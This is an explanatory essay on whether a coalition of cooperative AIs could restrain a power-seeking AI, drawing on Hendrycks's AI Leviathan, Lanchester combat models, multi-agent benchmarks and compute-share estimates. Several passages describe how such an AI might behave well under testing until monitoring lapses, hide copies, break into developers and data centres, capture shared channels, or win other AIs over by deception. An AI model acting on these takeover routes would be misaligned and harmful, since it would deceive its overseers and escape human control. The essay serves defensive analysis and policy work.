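# Can a coalition of cooperative AIs restrain a power-seeking AI?

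## The claim, its origin and its terms

Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, worry that an AI system could one day try to take control of money, machines, institutions or people without authorisation. They have proposed other AI systems as one safeguard. If many capable AIs exist, and most of them tend to cooperate with humans and with one another, they might together stop one that tries to take control.

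Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in *Open problems in AI X-Risk [PAIS #5]*, wrote that cooperative AIs "could help rein in misaligned agents or power-seeking AIs", but only if the collective has more power than the AI it opposes. They argued that tracking and regulating where GPUs, the chips most advanced AI runs on, go and how many accumulate in one place would make it less likely that a single AI becomes more powerful than all the others combined.

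The passage is one short entry in a long list of research problems, and it leaves open what counts as power and how to measure it. Woodside and Hendrycks argued that an AI would not control the others just because it was smarter than all of them, as the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. They gave two reasons to expect many AIs: groups of agents often decide better than a single agent, and people who hold some control have a motive not to hand all of it to one central system. They added that spreading power reduces the risk from malfunctions. If one agent could destroy humanity alone, one malfunction would be enough for catastrophe, but several agents might not fail at the same time. They conceded that a bad actor who is smarter than others can have outsized effects, and that power in the modern world is increasingly concentrated at the top.

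### Basic terms

An AI model is a trained program, and an instance is one running copy of it. A company can run many instances of the same model, all with the same training. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if between one and five companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three AIs, the world would contain "basically 10 minds". A coalition of a million instances may therefore have far fewer than a million independent members.

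An AI agent is a system that takes actions towards a goal over many steps, such as running software, sending messages or spending money, with little or no human direction. A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. A power-seeking AI (or "power-seeker") tries to gain or keep control over resources, systems or people beyond what it has authority to hold. An AI can have either of these properties without the other. A misaligned AI might merely do its job badly, and an AI that faithfully serves a human tyrant might seek a great deal of power on his behalf.

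Compute means the chips, and the time on them, used to train and run AI systems. An AI with more compute can run more instances or let each one work longer on a problem.

The term "cooperative AI" has a broad and a narrow use. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) covers problems of cooperation in general, in which agents look for ways to jointly improve their welfare, with examples ranging from driving on a motorway to keeping the peace between nations. The coalition argument requires a narrower use, in which a cooperative AI is a system disposed to work with humans and other AIs for shared benefit, including by helping to stop systems that break the rules. The coalition consists of such AIs, acting together against a power-seeker, and the humans and institutions behind them.

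An AI could come to seek power without anyone building in a wish for it. Power is useful for almost any goal, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, and developers have strong incentives to build agents that can accomplish a broad range of goals, so those agents have a reason to acquire power as a means. An agent tasked with raising a company's sales, for example, will do better with a larger budget, access to more accounts and nobody able to switch it off halfway. Some people would also deliberately deploy systems that gather power, because such systems would be more useful to them. These incentives explain how the tendency could arise, but not how strong it will be in a given system or how well training can suppress it. Researchers also work on power aversion, which means training models to avoid taking more power than a task requires. A coalition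 is a second line of defence in case that training fails.

### From OpenAI's founding to 2022

Sam Altman gave an early public version of the idea in December 2015, in an interview quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). The journalist Steven Levy was interviewing him and Elon Musk, co-chairs of the newly announced OpenAI, which then planned to make its work available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would also empower "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most humans are good, and their collective force contains the bad ones. In the same way, he thought it more likely that "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors" than that one AI would be a billion times more powerful than anything else. If there were only one such AI, he said, and it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands, nothing could counteract it.

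Altman compared a world of many AIs with a world that has a single overwhelming one. He did not discuss the cases in between, where many AIs exist but one holds a third or half of the available power. Those are the cases where Woodside and Hendrycks's condition matters.

The electronics magazine Elektor reported from the same interview that Musk wanted AI to develop as an extension of each person, not as a large central intelligence separate from people. In this early version of the claim, the defenders are therefore humans with AI tools, and the willingness to resist a tyrant comes from the humans.

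Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, objected that the exchange took human control for granted. Altman, Musk and Levy discussed who would use a superhuman AI, but he thought it would be harder to build one that anybody could use safely. He granted that OpenAI's approach, which relied on safety in numbers, made most sense if AI improved slowly, because the world would then probably end up with many AIs of roughly equal ability. But he argued that giving everyone their own AI would no longer help if one system leapt ahead of the rest within weeks.

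Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still considers a future in which people hold power "in a decentralized way" much better than one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence. But he now describes a different mechanism, in which companies, governments and society build resilience, for instance by using AI models to secure critical software before attackers find the flaws. He adds that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, and does not repeat the forecast that many AIs will stop the bad ones.

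Meanwhile the idea had entered the research literature. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in a 2022 appendix that cooperative AI systems "should be more likely to collectively domesticate egoistic or misaligned AIs." They classed cooperative AI as a protective measure against power-seeking, whereas power aversion would reduce the tendency itself. In a rough table of research areas, they gave cooperative AI the highest mark for importance and neglect, and the lowest for tractability.

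### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed the sentence into a proposal a year later. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes an "AI Leviathan", a body of many AIs that delegate their power to it in exchange for protection and order, with humans assisting. The name recalls the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, for whom the Leviathan was a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. The mechanism comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm.

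In Hendrycks's account, Boehm starts from the observation that domination by the strongest is common among social animals but less stable among humans. In a troop of capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first, has others groom him whenever he pleases and mates with the females he chooses. Human groups could in principle live like this, but weapons reduce the advantage of bodily strength, since a person of 100 pounds with a pistol can defeat a much larger opponent. Weaker individuals also band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, which Hendrycks considers the more important obstacle. Boehm called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, meaning a hierarchy in which the many are at the top and hold down the individual who would otherwise have ruled.

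A shared dislike of being dominated is enough to bring such a group together, even if its members are selfish. Hendrycks quotes another anthropologist, Harold Schneider, as saying that everyone would like to rule, but those who cannot would rather be equal than be ruled. This helps the proposal, because the main thesis of Hendrycks's paper is that competition between companies and between states will favour selfish AIs. In the world he predicts, a coalition of AIs that each prefer not to be ruled by another AI is easier to imagine than one that depends on altruism.

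Wanting to avoid domination by a rival does not by itself give an AI a reason to care whether the rival dominates people, so this motive protects humans less than it first appears to. The 2022 papers called for more than this, namely agents that help strangers, return favours and care whether others achieve their goals. Whom the coalition protects depends heavily on which of these two motives holds it together.

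Boehm's work also shows that banding together restrains bullies without removing the inclination to bully, which has survived thousands of generations of punishment. Would-be predators, in a phrase that Hendrycks quotes, "usually don't dare to express their predatory tendencies". They behave while the group is strong and watching. Hendrycks expects the same of capable AIs, which could behave well in tests and wait until monitoring lapses or until they have enough power. Deterring a power-seeking AI therefore doesn't reform it, so a coalition has to stay stronger than the AI for as long as the AI exists.

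Hendrycks argues mostly by analogy that the mechanism carries over to AIs. People who disagree about a great deal can still unite against a would-be dictator, and AIs with different goals could do the same. He also argues that laws and incentives can help prevent a malicious AI from appearing, but do little once one exists unless somebody can enforce them. At that stage, he regards a Leviathan as the best protection. He wants developers to build the technical infrastructure for open cooperation among AIs early. For comparison, the internet's designers left out security at the start, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it.

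He acknowledges that a Leviathan "would be useless" if a single agent were stronger than the rest combined. He adds that an equivalent of the pistol may be hard to find, since a robust AI may have few weak points, and warns that the AIs might collude against humans.

The analogy has one more gap, which concerns the condition that the rest of the group together outweigh its strongest member. Adult humans differ only modestly in strength, and they can't copy themselves. The strongest man in a band of thirty was never a match for the other twenty-nine at once, so Boehm's groups met the condition almost automatically, and their difficulty lay in organising. An AI with enough compute can run thousands or millions of instances of itself, so somebody has to check whether the other AIs together outweigh the strongest one.

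### The argument in seven premises

Stated in full, the claim that a coalition of cooperative AIs could restrain a power-seeker rests on seven premises.

1. The other AIs, with the humans and institutions behind them, together hold more power than the power-seeker. This is the condition that Woodside and Hendrycks stated, and the one that the concentration of compute threatens most directly.

2. The members can pool that power. Ten companies whose AIs cannot exchange information, do not trust each other's warnings or answer to rival governments may hold a great deal of power separately and bring little of it to bear. Hendrycks's call for early infrastructure addresses this premise.

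3. The pooled power is enough to stop the power-seeker, which may take more than matching it. If attack is easier than defence, a weaker attacker can still do irreparable damage to a stronger defender. If the power-seeker can hide copies of itself on many machines, finding and removing them may cost far more than making them did.

4. The coalition notices in time. Woodside and Hendrycks imagined an AI "watchdog" that detects rogue agents with substantial lead time, and they recorded the obvious objection, that detecting a rogue model once it is virtually unstoppable does not help anyone stop it.

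5. Enough of the members act. Opposing a power-seeker is costly and possibly dangerous, and each member may prefer to leave the work to the others. An AI may also lack the permission to intervene, or regard the matter as none of its business.

6. The other AIs do not side with the power-seeker. It might offer them a share of the gains, deceive them or break into them. It might also be a copy of the same model as they are, with the same goals. Every defection counts twice, since it takes power from one side and adds it to the other.

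7. The victors do not become the next threat. A body strong enough to defeat any single AI is by construction stronger than any single AI, and humans would then depend on its good behaviour.

The first three premises are about how much power each side has, how much of it remains when it is combined, and how much the task requires. The fourth is about time, and the last three are about what AIs would choose to do. Evidence for one kind of premise is little help in assessing another. For example, a complete survey of the world's chips would not show whether an AI will report a misbehaving copy of itself.

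The strength of the argument depends on all seven premises. Someone can be confident in each premise and still think there is only about an even chance that all of them are true. For example, if they give each premise a 90 percent chance of being true, provided that the ones before it are true, the chance that all seven are true is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent.

Strength on one premise can make up for some weaknesses on another. A coalition that holds nine-tenths of all power can still succeed if half its members stand aside, but one that holds barely more than half needs every member. A large surplus of power helps less if the warning comes too late, and under the seventh premise it makes matters worse, because the more the coalition outweighs its opponents, the harder it is for anyone to restrain the coalition. Even if a premise fails, the power-seeker may not win, because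 power aversion, human monitoring and ordinary computer security would still stand in its way. Hendrycks and Mazeika made a similarly modest claim about the closely related case of AI used as a weapon. They wrote that cooperative AI "could partially help" and that none of the research areas on their list would solve the problem by itself.

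## What it means for a coalition to have more power

In the coalition argument, power means the ability to bring about outcomes even when others oppose them. An AI that runs a port smoothly with its owners' approval has shown that it is competent. It also has power over the port if it can keep operating there after the owners decide to switch the AI off.

### Power, intelligence and resources

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He distinguishes these abilities from success in achieving objectives, so a system can be highly intelligent in his sense and still fail. He expects intelligence to yield power through activities like scientific research, engineering, persuasion and military or political strategy. All of these also require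 equipment, access or an audience.

Carlsmith finds a popular argument about AI power suggestive but far from airtight. It holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are cleverer, and that cleverer AIs would control the fate of humans in the same way. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without tools or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The most powerful human actors are groups with technology, such as countries and corporations. Carlsmith adds that AIs could also form groups and build technology, so the importance of groups and technology doesn't by itself favour the human side.

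Woodside and Hendrycks relied on the same gap in their comparison with the person who has the highest IQ, but they also named settings in which the comparison may fail. In environments with "structured criticality", as they call it, small differences can grow into large ones. Suppose two AIs search the same operating system for a security flaw, and one finds it an hour before the other. The first may be inside millions of machines before the second has found the flaw it needs to repair. Woodside and Hendrycks also worry about power concentrating at the top, and here they draw on "extremistan", Nassim Nicholas Taleb's name for domains in which a few extreme cases outweigh all the rest, as happens with wealth. He contrasts it with "mediocristan", where no single case changes the total much, as with body height. If power over computer networks follows the pattern of wealth, the most capable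 agent might hold a large part of it.

The IQ comparison is also weak because human brains all work within similar limits. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most hundreds of times per second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles per second, and that a brain has to fit inside a skull, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. The modest power of the cleverest human is therefore weak evidence about an AI whose lead over its rivals is much wider than any human's lead over another, though it is better evidence about a world of several AIs with similar abilities.

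Resources such as chips, money and weapons give their holder power only if the holder can use them in the contest. A cloud company may own a tenth of the world's AI chips but have rented nearly all of them to customers. A government may have the legal authority to seize a data centre but no staff who could run it. Chip counts are a convenient measure of power, but they are weak evidence of who could use the chips in an emergency.

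### A working inequality

To see how the parts of the argument interact, it helps to pretend for a moment that power is a single quantity. The inequality below is a simplification for that purpose, not a result from the research literature. It has four terms:

- *s*, the power share, is the power-seeker's fraction of all the power held by everyone who could take part.
- *j*, the joining share, is the fraction of the remaining power whose holders act against the power-seeker.
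- *e*, the pooling efficiency, is how much of the members' separate power survives when they act together, from 0 to 1.
- *d*, the stopping ratio, is how many units of power it takes to stop one unit of the power-seeker's. It is above 1 when attack is easier than defence.

The coalition wins if

*j* · *e* · (1 − *s*) > *d* · *s*

The left side starts from everything the power-seeker does not hold, then removes the part that stays out of the fight and the part that coordination uses up. The right side is the power-seeker's share multiplied by the cost of stopping it. Solving for *s* gives the critical share, above which the coalition can no longer win:

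*s\** = *je* / (*je* + *d*)

The familiar condition that no single AI may be stronger than the rest combined assumes that all the other AIs join the coalition, that they lose no power in coordination, and that attack has no advantage, so one unit of power stops one unit. In that case *j*, *e* and *d* are all 1 and the critical share is one half.

Now suppose that half of the others join, that they keep 60 percent of their power when they act together, and that stopping the power-seeker takes one and a half times its own power. Then *je* is 0.3, and the critical share is 0.3 / 1.8, or one sixth. A power-seeker with 20 percent of all power wins, although the others hold 80 percent, because the coalition can use only 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and needs 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.30.

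| Joining share *j* | Pooling efficiency *e* | Stopping ratio *d* | Critical share *s\** |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 59% |

These values are illustrations, not estimates. In the last row, where defence is easier than attack, a well-organised coalition can stop an AI that holds more than half of all power.

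The critical share depends only on the ratio *je*/*d*. The coalition facing the power-seeker with 20 percent has a ratio of 0.2 and needs more than 0.25. It would match the power-seeker if the joining share rose from 0.5 to 0.625, if the pooling efficiency rose from 0.6 to 0.75, or if the stopping ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.2.

### Why separate forces may not add up

Pooling efficiency depends partly on whether the members act at the same time. In *Aircraft in Warfare*, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) worked out how much strength an army loses by fighting one part at a time. With swords and shields, a man ordinarily faces one opponent at a time, so a general with twice the numbers cannot use them all at once. With rifles, many men can aim at the same target, so how fast an army loses men depends on how many enemies are shooting at it.

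Let *B* and *R* be the numbers on a blue and a red side, and let *b* and *r* be how many opponents each blue or red fighter puts out of action per unit of time. Then the losses on each side follow

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR* and d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time, and integrating the result shows that *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, blue's numbers cannot reach zero, so blue wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its effectiveness per fighter times the square of its numbers, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

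Suppose a force of 6 faces three groups of 3, and all fighters are equally good. If the groups join up, their strength is 9² = 81 against 6² = 36, and they win with 6 or 7 of their 9 fighters left. If the force of 6 fights them one at a time, each group reduces its strength by only 3² = 9. After three battles, its strength is 36 − 9 − 9 − 9 = 9, so 3 attackers survive, and all 9 defenders are gone. In Lanchester's own example, an army of 50,000 is an even match for armies of 40,000 and 30,000 that it meets in turn. If those two armies unite first, they are nearly twice as strong as their opponent.

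The mathematician Niall MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, gives the general rule that a force the enemy can split into *N* equal parts and fight in turn has only 1/*N* of its united strength. Because strength grows with the square of numbers, the split force is equivalent to a united force 1/√*N* its size. In the inequality, this means a pooling efficiency of about 0.58 for three groups and 0.32 for ten. Even if everyone joins and attack has no advantage, the critical share then falls from 50 percent to 37 percent for three groups and 24 percent for ten. The attacker in the example held 6 of the 15 fighters, or 40 percent, which is above the critical share for three groups.

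By the same reasoning, Lanchester concluded that if reinforcements arrive as a stream of very small detachments, their combined fighting value approaches zero, however many there are in total. Millions of personal AI assistants would be in this position if each resisted alone.

The square law also gives numbers more weight than individual quality. Lanchester imagined a machine-gunner who does as much damage as 16 riflemen. An army would need 250 such gunners to replace 1,000 riflemen, so each gunner is worth only four riflemen. Each gunner draws the fire that would otherwise be spread over four men, so he lasts a quarter as long. By the same arithmetic, if an AI's instances are each four times as effective as everyone else's, that advantage helps it only as much as having twice as many instances would.

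AIs would presumably fight by breaking into one another's systems, seizing accounts and cutting off access. Lanchester's reasoning applies to the extent that many agents can act against one target at once and wear it down. A power-seeker might break into one company after another, while the companies it has not yet reached carry on as normal, unaware of the attack. If it captures each victim's chips, it could attack the next company with more instances than before, whereas Lanchester's attacker only loses fighters.

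Lanchester found that the square law does not apply when soldiers fire into an area without seeing individual targets. Strength is then proportional to numbers, and concentration brings no direct advantage. Under that rule, the three groups of 3 defeat the force of 6 whether they fight together or in turn. MacKay describes another exception, in which a small force with far better technology faces a very large one. The small force finds targets everywhere, while its enemies cannot use their numerical advantage, so it can win at least the early stages of a battle that it should lose under the square law.

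Historical evidence for the square law is also poor. MacKay reports that it does not fit well-documented battles closely, and that the best-fitting exponents vary enormously between battles. *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) examined several air campaigns and found no square law in the fighting itself, but did find a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence. That asymmetry is a reason to keep the stopping ratio as a separate term. Lanchester's model explains how a larger total can lose to a smaller one, but its numbers are not a basis for predicting a conflict between AIs.

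### What AIs lose and gain by acting together

Groups of AI agents lose some of their ability even when nobody attacks them. *Silo-Bench* (2026) measured this by dividing the information needed for a task among several agents and comparing their success with that of a single agent that had all of it. Teams of two lost between 15 and 49 percent of the single agent's performance. Teams of fifty lost between 80 and 100 percent on the harder tasks, and their members communicated less densely even though they needed to exchange more information. Task difficulty was not the main obstacle, because the single agent scored only about 15 percentage points lower on the hardest level than on the easiest.

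*Silo-Bench* set a demanding standard, since no rival company's AI will start with all the information in one place. But a coalition faces the same kind of problem. One company may see strange network traffic, another a suspicious purchase of computing time and a third an unexplained change in a model's behaviour. Somebody has to put these signs together before anyone knows there is an attack.

Agents can lose information at several points when they share what they know. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents with different views of a problem did worse together than one agent could do alone, on tasks that each could solve. The study traces the loss to four stages of conversation: establishing common ground, asking for missing information, combining the answers, and working out the solution again from the combined facts. The agents sometimes made up facts that neither had stated. In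 a coalition, an invented fact could lead members to act against the wrong AI.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested whether a fixed amount of compute achieves more in one agent or in several, which is close to what pooling efficiency measures. Across 260 configurations, adding agents tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time. It also reduced performance on tasks that required many software tools, because each agent had too little of the budget left to handle them. Errors did less damage when the system had a checkpoint that caught them before they spread.

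Pooling efficiency depends heavily on the type of work. According to *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), teams tend to gain on work that splits into independent parts and to lose on work in which each step depends on the one before. A coalition would have to do both kinds. Its pooling efficiency could be high when it searches a million computers for copies of a rogue program, but low when it then has to decide which data centres to disconnect, and in what order, without shutting down a hospital.

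Better organisation recovers some of the loss. The system in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) restricts which agents talk to each other, which limits the overhead while keeping much of the benefit of parallel work. But *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, cites an analysis of seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks, which found that they often performed little better than a single agent. Better instructions alone did not fix the frameworks' failures, which required deeper changes to how the agents worked together.

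All these experiments took place under friendlier conditions than a coalition would face, because the agents shared a task and nobody was trying to deceive them or take them over. The experiments may also understate what newer models can do. Still, they suggest that a pooling efficiency of 1 is a poor default assumption.

Relations between companies and governments would further reduce the power a coalition could use. To act together, rival companies might have to show one another their security logs, unpatched flaws and details of their best models, all of which they normally keep secret. Their systems may use different formats and permissions, so an agent at one company may have no account at another and no way to prove that its warning is genuine. Waiting for human approval can also delay a response. If a company's AIs can block an intruder within seconds but need a signature that takes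 a day, they can use very little of their power on the first day.

Coalitions of AIs also have advantages that human alliances lack. Carlsmith notes that artificial systems are much easier to duplicate than brains and can share information more easily. A member that learned to recognise the power-seeker's methods could send the others a working detector within minutes, whereas a human expert would have to train colleagues one by one. A coalition could also run many copies of its best defender wherever members have chips to spare.

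But the power-seeker can also copy itself, and its instances share one origin and have fewer reasons to keep secrets from one another. The inequality assumes that the power-seeker loses no power when its instances work together, which is probably too generous. If it keeps only 80 percent of its power, the coalition's 60 percent becomes a relative efficiency of 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In the worked example, this raises the critical share from one sixth to one fifth, so the power-seeker with 20 percent exactly matches the coalition.

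Woodside and Hendrycks recorded the objection that cooperation increases connectivity, which makes failures spread faster and gives the most extreme agents more influence. For example, a shared channel for sending one another urgent software updates would raise the members' pooling efficiency, but a power-seeker that captured the channel could use it to get into every member at once. The coalition would need connections that carry warnings quickly and still let each member check what arrives before acting on it.

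### Several kinds of power

The inequality's biggest simplification is treating power as one number. An AI could have power through computer networks, money, physical force or persuasion, and it can't always easily convert one kind into another. An AI with money can buy chips only if someone will sell them and deliver them in time. Controlling a bank's computers would not by itself let an AI get a police officer to act, though a forged order might.

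Lanchester concluded that nobody could reduce the strength of a fleet entirely to simple arithmetic, because one ship may be stronger than another at one range and weaker at another. The same problem arises with AIs if one could defeat another in a contest over computer networks but lose to it in a contest over public opinion.

With three contestants, there may be no strongest one. Suppose A is best in computer networks, second in money and last in physical force. B is best in money, second in force and last in networks. C is best in force, second in networks and last in money. Then B beats A in two of the three fields, C beats B in two, and A beats C in two.

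An average can also hide a dangerous lead. A power-seeker might have 40 percent of all power in computer networks, 10 percent in persuasion, 5 percent in money and 1 percent in physical force. Its average is 14 percent, below the critical share of one sixth from the worked example, but its share in networks is far above that level. Whether this is enough to win depends on what victory requires. If the power-seeker could do irreversible damage through networks alone, the coalition would have to beat it there, and soldiers and money would help only to the extent that they could affect that contest. If it needs power stations, repair crews and spare parts to survive for more than a few weeks, the humans who control them could defeat it without winning any contest online.

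It is therefore safer to apply the inequality separately to each field in which a loss could decide the outcome, using that field's values for all four terms. The answers will be rough. If *je*/*d* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, the critical share could be from 9 to 29 percent, which is too wide a range for a regulator to set a safe limit on how much power one AI may hold.

The inequality is more useful for comparing policies, such as spreading power more widely. If four AIs hold equal power and one turns against the rest, the rogue has 25 percent, and the coalition needs *je*/*d* to exceed one third. If ten AIs hold equal power, the rogue has 10 percent, and *je*/*d* only needs to exceed one ninth. Spreading power from four AIs to ten therefore helps the coalition, unless the extra divisions cut *je*/*d* to a third of its former value or less. That could happen. If ten rival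 companies were half as willing to join as four, and half as good at working together, *je*/*d* would fall to a quarter of its former value, and the coalition would be worse off.

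## How concentrated computing power changes the balance

Woodside and Hendrycks linked their condition to the distribution of GPUs, and chips are the part of an AI's power that outsiders can count most easily. A few companies make them, customers pay billions for them, and the largest data centers use as much electricity as a city. How much power an AI gets from its share of the world's chips depends on several intermediate steps.

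### From chips to power

An AI model does nothing until it runs on chips. Each instance takes up some of their capacity, so the number that can run at once is roughly

instances = (chips × algorithmic efficiency) / compute per instance

If each chip can serve 20 instances, an AI with 100,000 chips can run 2 million instances, or 1 million with twice the compute each. Extra chips make a single instance faster only up to a point, because a language model has to write one word at a time. Beyond that point, more chips are mainly useful for running more instances or making more attempts at the same problem.

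Developers also use chips to build better models, both for training and for the experiments that show which training methods work. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and running its products for around a billion users. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A million H100-equivalents would be enough for dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Whoever holds more chips can therefore run more instances now and may have more capable ones later.

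Algorithmic efficiency is how much useful work a model gets out of each chip. If an AI holds a fraction *c* of all chips and gets *a* times as much from each one as everybody else does, its effective share is

*ac* / (*ac* + 1 − *c*)

With 10 percent of the chips and a threefold lead in efficiency, the effective share is 0.3 / 1.2, or 25 percent. A twofold lead gives 18 percent, which is already above the critical share of one sixth in the earlier worked example. A lead in efficiency can disappear faster than a lead in chips, because rivals can copy a better algorithm. It can also go unnoticed, because the algorithm doesn't show up in sales records or satellite images.

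The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from computing power to political power. A government may own almost no AI chips and still command an army, courts and a police force. Running more instances of an AI also brings diminishing returns. If 10,000 instances are already searching a program for flaws, another 10,000 will mostly find the same ones.

People may strengthen the link between compute and power themselves. Hendrycks described how companies that give their AIs open-ended goals might also let them spend the company's money, direct other AIs, and hire or fire staff. An AI with these permissions could turn compute into money and labour without stealing anything. An AI's share of compute is a reasonable first estimate of its power over computer networks or how fast it can do research, but a poor guide to its physical force and legal authority.

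### Three shares that people confuse

"Share of the world's compute" can mean the chips a company owns, the chips a developer uses (owned or rented), or the chips running copies of one particular model. These shares differ widely. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with computing power equal to roughly 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in 2026 to rent all of it. That computing power counts towards SpaceXAI's share of ownership and Anthropic's share of use. How much of it runs any one version of Claude is not public.

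A power-seeking AI would start with the chips that run its own copies, and it might not control all of those. A copy that answers a customer's tax questions usually can't contact other copies and may exist only for that conversation. An AI's share of all running copies matters most if its copies can coordinate, or if they act alike without coordinating.

If the AI took over its developer's internal systems, it could stop training runs and use those chips to run more copies of itself. Its share of computing power would then rise towards the total share its developer uses. That total is the most useful of the three figures for judging the danger from a particular model, because an AI is likely to have more access inside its own developer than anywhere else, and it could redirect the chips without anyone buying or moving them.

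The AI would get the ownership share only if it also took control of both the company that owns the chips and the machines its other customers use to run other models. Until then, that company could lock the AI out or switch off the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from several such companies. Google DeepMind relies mainly on chips owned by its parent, Google, so no outside company can cut off most of its compute. Two developers that use the same amount of compute can therefore differ in how easily outsiders could stop their AIs.

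Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that cloud companies host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on chips over which the developer may have no operational control. An AI that had captured its developer would have to capture the cloud company separately to redirect those chips.

When a power-seeking AI steals computing power, it increases its own supply and reduces everyone else's. Suppose an AI has taken over a developer that uses 12 percent of the world's compute, and then breaks into data centres that hold another 8 percent. Its share grows by two thirds, to 20 percent, while everyone else's falls from 88 to 80 percent. The ratio of its compute to everyone else's rises from 0.14 to 0.25, an increase of more than four fifths.

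Buying compute is slower and leaves more traces. Renting 1 percent of the world's operating compute would have cost nearly $2 billion a year at about $1.34 per H100-equivalent hour, the price Epoch AI assumes for a large contract in late 2025. An AI might be able to raise that much through a front company, but it would also need a seller with chips to spare. Epoch AI reported that rental prices had risen by about 30 percent by May 2026, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying up capacity. In a market this tight, an AI that wanted several percent more within days would have to take chips from people who were using them, and those people would probably notice.

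### Who has the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Probably 12 to 16 million of these were in operation, depending on how long installation took. Google owned about a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, the five largest American data-centre operators (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

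The use of computing power is less concentrated than its ownership. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five leading developers. The last column shows each central estimate divided by 16 million and by 12 million.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of operating compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% |
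| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% |

The central estimates total 38 to 51 percent of operating compute. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, systems that choose which advertisements and posts people see, and models for images, biology or robotics.

If compute were the same thing as power, none of these developers would clearly have exceeded the critical share of one sixth (about 17 percent), even if its AI had taken over every chip the developer used. But DeepMind's share could have been as high as 21 percent, and an AI that captured all of Google's chips would have had about 25 percent. These figures are for December 2025, and Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing faster than the industry in 2026.

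Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the compute sold. That figure leaves out compute they rent abroad and chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, which would be at most about half a percent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2.

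Trade policy could increase China's computing power faster than domestic chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Epoch AI counts an H200 as equal to an H100, so Chinese companies would go from about one million H100-equivalents to four million. If the world's stock triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, China's four million would still be only about 7 percent of the total. A coalition could manage without Chinese computing power more easily than without Chinese officials, whose help it would need if a power-seeking AI ran on machines in China.

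The *Compute Forecast* from the scenario website Europe 2031 assumes that Europe's current share is 5 percent. That figure is based on where data centres are located, while the Chinese figure is based on who owns the chips, so the two are not directly comparable.

The largest single sites hold only a small part of world compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts. Colossus 2 followed with 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 uses less electricity than New Carlisle but has more computing power, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100 chips. If world compute has kept tripling each year, that is perhaps 2 or 3 percent of it. An AI that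 captured one site, even the largest, would still be far from the shares that decide the contest.

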